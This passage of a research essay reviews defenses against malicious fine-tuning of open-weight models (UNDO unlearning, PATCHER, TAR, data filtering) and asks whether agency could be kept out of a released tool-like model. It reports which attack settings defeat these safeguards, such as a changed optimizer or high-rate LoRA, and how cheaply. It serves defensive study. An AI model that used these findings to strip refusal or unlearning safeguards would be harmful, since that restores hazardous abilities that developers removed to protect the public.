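Each P is the model's performance on the unwanted ability after a relearning attack. A robustness of 0 means UNDO added nothing, and 1 means the model resists relearning as well as one that was never trained on the material. On the Korean and arithmetic models from the earlier experiments, robustness rose with α, but repairing the copy also took more training. At its strongest, UNDO matched perfect filtering while using 60 to 80 percent of the compute that retraining would take. The developer also had to label only about 0.01 percent of the original training data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

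UNDO would still add $30 million to $40 million to the cost of a $50 million training run. The extra cost would be much smaller for developers who already plan to train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, a common way to cut running costs, because they would only need to apply unlearning to the larger model first.

The method did less well on a real model. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma 2 2B with α = 0.25, which kept three-quarters of every weight. In seven kinds of attack, the hazardous WMDP knowledge came back more slowly than after unlearning alone. But the general knowledge score was 4.88 percent lower on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The team attributes this to undertraining, since they repaired the copy on 0.015 percent as much text as the original training used. That explanation is plausible, but the strong results come only from models of up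 to 300 million parameters and attacks of 500 steps.

### Simulating a longer attack

Simulating longer attacks had made TAR more resistant. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) takes this further with a method called PATCHER, which protects refusals. In each round, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful answers for 300 steps and records the change in its weights, δ. The developer then spends 1,000 steps lowering this loss:

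loss = w · L_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − w) · L_safe(θ)

L_safe is the ordinary training loss on safe responses to harmful requests, θ is the model's current weights, and w was 0.5. The model therefore learns to refuse harmful requests both with its current weights and with the attack's changes added to them. TAR simulates a new attack for every update, while PATCHER uses each simulated attack for 1,000 updates. PATCHER's fifteen rounds took 2.25 times as long as ordinary refusal training, slightly less time than TAR took.

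PATCHER's developers tested it on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, by fine-tuning for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 school mathematics problems. For three standard sets of requests, the table shows the percentage that then got a fully harmful answer.

| Defense | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 56.0 | 38.8 | 58.6 |
| Booster | 57.4 | 43.4 | 63.9 |
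| Vaccine | 72.6 | 48.5 | 71.7 |
| TAR | 91.2 | 79.6 | 93.5 |
| PATCHER | 18.2 | 18.1 | 26.5 |

Simulating only 50 attack steps gave little protection. Going from 50 to 300 improved it quickly, and going further brought smaller gains.

The protection was much weaker under other conditions. When the harmful examples came from a different collection, the AdvBench figure was 71.4 percent, compared with 76.1 percent for ordinary refusal training. On Llama 3 8B, it was 56.4 percent, compared with 90.7 percent. Changing only the optimization algorithm raised the average across the three sets from 4.0 to 44.9 percent, and using LoRA at a higher learning rate raised it above 60 percent. The PATCHER paper reports these weaknesses and suggests simulating more kinds of attacker. The default attack was also mild, since four-fifths of its data was mathematics, which a determined attacker would leave out.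 Nobody outside the team appears to have tested PATCHER, and it was not among the six defenses that Zloczower and colleagues attacked.

The inventors' own theory suggests a limit to scaling. They bound the relative error in the developer's updates, meaning how far each update points from the one that would really help after an attack. Leaving out smaller terms, the bound has the form

error ≤ a · T_attack + b · (T_attack − T_simulated)

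where the two T's are the numbers of steps in the real and simulated attacks, and a and b depend on the learning rate and on how sharply the loss curves. Suppose a and b are both 0.0001. Against a 2,000-step attack, simulating 300 steps gives a bound of 0.37, and simulating all 2,000 lowers it to 0.20. Against a 10,000-step attack, even a full simulation leaves it at 1.0, where the theory no longer guarantees that an update helps. This is only an upper bound, so the true error could be smaller, but it gives no reason to expect that more simulation can keep pace with an attacker who trains for longer.

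### Why filtering and UNDO last

PATCHER and TAR leave the unwanted ability in the model and try to make it hard to access. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that refusal safeguards of this kind can fail without any fine-tuning, because the model keeps the knowledge from its original training.

A model trained on filtered data has no stored knowledge of the subject for an attacker to recover. UNDO starts from a model that has this knowledge, destroys much of the structure that held it, and repairs the model using outputs that don't contain the unwanted ability. In both cases the attacker has to teach the material instead of uncovering it, so the protection lasts about as long as an ordinary model takes to learn the subject. Specialist biology takes a long time to learn because it consists of many separate facts that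 the training data has to supply.

This might not help with agency. UNDO's robustness score measures progress from plain unlearning towards perfect filtering, which matters only if the two are far apart. If a model with no agentic training learned to be an agent almost as fast as one whose agency had only been suppressed, even a perfect score would add almost no protection. The gap was wide for Korean, but nobody appears to have measured it for agentic skills.

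### Is agency more like biology or like toxicity?

Filtering has not worked for every kind of behavior. Two other teams removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from their training data. After safety training, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues ran further attacks on one team's models and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning either.

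They suspect the difference depends on how much precise information a behavior requires. A model can be rude or try to comply with a harmful request without any precise knowledge, but it can't state which mutations let a virus spread through the air unless it has learned them, and only a small share of documents contain such facts. This is a guess made after seeing the results, but it fits the rest of the evidence that Casper and colleagues review. Filtering out a whole scientific field seems to last, while filtering out a propensity or a niche scientific topic does not. The details of the filter also matter, since OpenAI's attempt to filter gpt-oss's training data was ineffective.

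The niche topics may be the closest parallel to agency. Filtering probably failed on them because it left the surrounding field in place, so the model needed only a few examples to learn what was missing. A general-purpose tool-like model would be in the same position, since it could already write code, interpret an error message and list the steps of a plan. Agentic training would mostly have to connect these abilities. A model's willingness to keep working on a task looks even more like toxicity, because it requires no special information.

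Earlier evidence suggested that filtering works better against complex behavior than simple behavior, which would make it more promising as a safeguard for long tasks. But on this account, complexity isn't what protected the biology models. A fifty-step task is complex, but it mostly requires knowledge that the model has for other reasons and that no small set of documents teaches. A developer could remove every recorded agent run and leave millions of pages in which people debug programs, follow manuals and explain what they tried next. Removing those pages too would make the model bad at programming.

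Casper and colleagues list as an open problem whether unwanted abilities can emerge from filtered data. They mention abilities closely intertwined with useful ones, such as attacking and defending computer systems. Agency seems a harder case than cybersecurity because nearly every useful ability contributes to it.

Filtering could still work for a narrow tool. A model trained only on paired sentences in two languages would lack almost everything an agent needs, so its weights would be little help to someone who wanted to build one. This filtering would be at least as extensive as the filtering that worked for biology. But the result would be a translator, which developers who release general models would not accept as a substitute.

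### Going below the never-trained baseline

Teaching a model wrong lessons about agency might make it learn the skill more slowly than a model that never had it. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with biology. They had another model rewrite the WMDP papers with errors, subtle in one version and obvious in another, and mixed the rewritten papers into the last stage of training. The models seemed slightly slower to learn the real material during an attack. But overall the false documents gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and they often raised the biology scores, perhaps because they familiarized the models with the subject and its style of question.

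A developer might similarly train a model on examples of agents that lose track of their plans or give up early. The biology result suggests that such examples might teach the model the format of agentic work (the tool calls and their results), so an attacker would only have to correct the bad habits.

The other way to go below the baseline is to obstruct learning directly, as PATCHER does. In the agentic version, the developer would simulate agentic fine-tuning, record the change in the weights, and train the model to stop after one task even with that change added. But agentic training and ordinary customization probably move the weights in similar directions. After PATCHER, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 29.6 percent on school mathematics with full fine-tuning, but only 16.6 to 20.0 percent with LoRA. The low learning rate may explain some of that shortfall, but the PATCHER paper suggests that a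 model trained to ignore small changes to its weights also learns less from them. If the developer used the same method to obstruct training on ordinary office work and programming, it would presumably interfere more with customers' fine-tuning.

### Is a small added cost worth having?

Enough fine-tuning defeats any safeguard, so researchers disagree about how useful a delay is. Both views appear within the same group, and even in the same papers. For example, Stephen Casper is a lead author of both the review and the filtering study.

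The argument for defenses that only make an attack harder is that the developer has no better option. O'Brien and colleagues see data filtering as useful as one layer among several, and Rosati and colleagues see some use even in defenses that a capable attacker can undo.

The opposing argument is that the added cost is tiny in absolute terms, perhaps minutes of computing and tens of dollars. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether tamper resistance can impose a meaningful barrier. If the 10,000-step attack on the filtered models costs about $136, a 300-step attack would cost about $4, so a roughly thirtyfold improvement in durability adds only about $132. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps already has the hardware, code and expertise to run more. Zloczower and colleagues cite an old rule from research on attacking image classifiers that few realistic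 attackers can run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the value of a delay depends on who is attacking and what else they must buy. Training data for hazardous biology may cost tens of thousands of dollars, so a defense that forces an attacker to obtain it adds a lot to the attacker's expenses. Data for training agency is cheap, so a defense that only forces the attacker to collect trajectories adds little. The extra computing is also small, unless the attacker wants a very strong agent.

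Safeguards that make fine-tuning only modestly harder might do more to deter people with no harmful purpose. Much of the fine-tuning that turns tools into agents would presumably be done for convenience, and someone who wants a model to sort invoices may give up after an afternoon of failed attempts. If the developer is worried about the number of autonomous systems, stopping casual users has some value even though a specialist can remove the safeguard. But a casual user who gives up on one model can download another.

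### Agents that anyone can already download

The leading open-weight models are not tool-like. The gpt-oss models had extensive agentic training, and the developers of more recent models advertise the same ability. The technical report on GLM-5, released by Z.ai in 2026, is subtitled "from vibe coding to agentic engineering", and the one on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is subtitled "Visual agentic intelligence". These subtitles show what the developers were aiming for, not how well the models do on long tasks, but they leave little doubt that agentic training is now a selling point.

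Someone who wants an agent can therefore start from one of these models instead of the protected one. They can also run an open agent on their own computers and train the protected model on the agent's trajectories, since no terms of service would forbid it and no provider would see the logs.

The safeguard would therefore matter mainly while the protected model was clearly better at single tasks than any open agent, and that advantage would be temporary. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. If a developer published a tool-like model as strong as the best closed systems, and open agents caught up at that pace, the safeguard would have to hold for roughly that long. That is easier than resisting attacks permanently, but even the 10,000-step attack on the filtered biology models took less than a day.
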